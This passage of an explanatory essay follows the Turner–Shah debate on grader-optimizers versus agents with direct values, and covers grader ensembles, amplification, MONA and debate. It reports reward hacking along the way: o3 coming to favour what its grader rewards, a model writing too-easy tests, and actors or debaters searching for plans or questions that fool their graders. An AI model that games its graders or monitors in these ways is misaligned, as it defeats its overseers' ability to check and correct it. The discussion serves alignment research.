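Shah answered that designers often don't know what the agent should want. They may want it only to do scientific research, or to help them think more clearly about their own values. Trainers who teach an agent to value something directly have to decide whether to reward diamonds or sapphires. A human grader can admit to not knowing which is better and give the highest mark to a plan that would help them decide. Shah suspected that a third design would suit such tasks best, but if he had to choose between a grader-optimizer and an agent with direct values, he would pick the grader-optimizer.

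Foster pointed out that trainers don't need an exact definition to instil a direct value. Researchers have used human feedback to train a simulated agent to do a backflip without having to define one precisely. He thought the main benefit of a grader was that designers could change the agent's behaviour after training by changing the grader, but he noted that some direct values are flexible in a similar way. For example, an agent that values helping injured people has to find out what would help each one.

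Not knowing the final goal isn't a decisive reason to make grades the goal, because designers could try to make the agent want to find out what people want and act on it. They would still have to ensure that the agent cares about what people want and not about hearing them say they are satisfied. This is Turner's distinction between caring about diamonds and caring about high marks for diamonds.

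### Comparing the two designs stage by stage

In the comments under *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner tried to find where he and Shah disagree by dividing the designers' work into two stages. The entries for Shah are Turner's guesses.

| Stage | Design | Turner | Shah, according to Turner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended motive | Grader-optimizer | Very, very hard | Hard |
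| Giving the agent the intended motive | Values-executor | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Getting good results once it has that motive | Grader-optimizer | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good results once it has that motive | Values-executor | Hard | Hard |

Turner thought he and Shah disagreed mainly about the first stage, where he considers direct values much easier to instil than a desire for grades. Even in the entries for Shah, values-executors are slightly easier overall. But Shah thinks both stages depend on accurate evaluation, so adding up their difficulties may count one problem twice.

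Later evidence casts doubt on Turner's claim that instilling a desire for grades is "very, very hard", at least when the desire is partial. OpenAI's o3 became more inclined to do what it believed its grader rewarded, although nobody set out to teach it this. The finding does little to help anyone build a grader-optimizer, because the second stage still requires a grader that the agent can't exploit. It is also bad news for anyone who wants a values-executor, since the agent may acquire a desire for high grades alongside the intended value.

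Shah also challenged anyone who thinks values-executors are safer to describe a way for a grader-optimizer to fail that has no counterpart for a values-executor. The failure has to involve a bad outcome, not just a bad motive. For example, a grader-optimizer called Bob might hack his own brain so that he feels he has lots of diamonds. Shah gave a counterpart for this failure, in which Bob is a values-executor whose trainers rewarded him when he saw diamonds, so he came to value the sight of them and hacks his brain to provide it.

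Both stories are possible, but one can be much more likely than the other, and pairing them doesn't show which. The first Bob can fail even if his trainers gave him exactly the motive they intended, while the second fails only if they instilled the wrong value.

### Attempts to repair the grader

Some readers looked for ways to remove the weakness while keeping the actor and the grader. Turner advised against adding such complications and replied to each of the main suggestions.

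One proposal is to use an *ensemble*, a group of graders that must all approve a plan. Turner objected that none of the graders embodies the goal, so the actor would still be trying to trick each of them, but this doesn't show that the design would fail. Suppose there are five graders, and each wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand, independently of the others. A bad plan then has a one in 10¹⁵ chance of fooling all five. An actor that considers a million bad plans at random has about a one in a billion chance of finding one that does. But if there are 10²⁰ bad plans, about 100,000 of them fool every grader, and an actor that understands the graders can search for those. The protection is weaker still if the graders share mistakes, which is likely if they learned from similar data.

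Another suggestion is to make the grader and the actor more intelligent together. Supporters of amplification hope to start with a human overseer and an AI less capable than a human, and to keep the overseer slightly ahead. Turner denies that judging a plan is easier than devising a misleading one, and that objection applies here too. The AI also helps build the next overseer, and if it wants high marks from the current overseer, its help is reliable only where that overseer can check it.

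Designers could also penalize the actor for thinking about the grader's weaknesses. To do this, they would have to understand the actor's thoughts, which may be much harder than checking its finished plans. Turner thought this would give up one of the scheme's main attractions, which is that evaluation is normally easier than generation. The program that looks for forbidden thoughts would also be a grader, and the actor might find thoughts that fool it.

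A commenter asked why designers couldn't clearly define adversarial plans and forbid them. Turner answered that an adversary would look for plans just outside any definition, and that alignment researchers had failed to find a clear definition in more than ten years. The commenter replied that very few people had tried, and that nobody expects a discovery before someone makes it. This is a fair criticism of Turner's appeal to past failure. His first point is stronger, but it doesn't prove that every definition would miss some adversarial plans.

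Turner thought grading would go wrong even if no plan was deliberately misleading. He imagined being a grader who has to rate how happy the world would be under a plan to help at a soup kitchen, hold doors open and work with children. The plan seems good, but it is unclear whether to rate it 20 or 0.1. Another copy of the grader, rating a plan for political activism, might use a completely different scale, and neither copy knows what the other has done. The actor could then win by choosing whichever plan happened to get an inflated rating. Designers could reduce this problem by fixing a scale in advance or having graders compare plans in pairs, so it is a less fundamental objection than the others.

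### Using graders in training

The last possible repair on Turner's list is to use the grader during training to make the AI care about diamonds. He had no objection to this, and the trainers in his own diamond story do much the same. Designers can therefore follow his advice and still use reward models, human ratings and AI-assisted overseers, as long as they use them to instil a motive other than the desire for good ratings.

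Shah concluded that the advice should make little difference to research. Designers who want a direct goal still have to notice if the agent develops a slightly different one, and he thought amplification, debate and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) would help with this. Turner disagreed strongly. He expected researchers who thought in terms of grader optimization to waste time looking for graders that no agent could exploit, instead of studying how rewards change a network.

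A model can still exploit a grader that designers use only in training. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers when an AI system is likely to exploit another model that helps to train or check it. The risk is greater if the helper supplies the training signal, or if the system understands its own situation or has more computing power to find an exploit. The risk is smaller if the helper only inspects the system for signs of an unintended goal and the result doesn't affect the system's training. In amplification, designers may be able to steer the optimization away from inputs that could fool the helper.

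#### Rewarding one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to weaken the incentive in 2025. They called it MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action according to all the rewards that follow it. MONA uses only the reward for the current step and an overseer's judgement of how useful that step looks for the future:

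ordinary training: reward now + rewards from later steps

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval of this step

In one experiment with MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because this made the later reward easier to get. Under MONA, the later reward did not affect how the model learned to write tests. It wrote tests that the overseer approved of, which kept it from making them too easy.

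MONA stops rewarding a model for setting up a trick over several steps, unless the overseer approves of the steps. It doesn't prevent a single step from fooling the overseer, and it can keep the model from learning good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. It also doesn't determine what the model will come to value. The model might value good tests, or it might value approval, which would make it the kind of approval-directed agent that Turner warns against.

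#### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge is a grader, and a debater that cared only about the verdict would be a grader-optimizer. Designers rely on the opposing debater to expose any tricks it tries. Debate seems to violate Turner's non-adversarial principle, since the designers deliberately create a conflict, but the debaters work against each other as well as trying to persuade the judge.

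One known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many parts that its honest opponent can't find the faulty one in a reasonable time. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that reduces this problem. One debater breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so it doesn't have to identify the exact mistake. They proved that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The judge still has to be right about the simple questions that remain at the end, and a debater trained to win has an incentive to steer the debate towards questions that the judge gets wrong.
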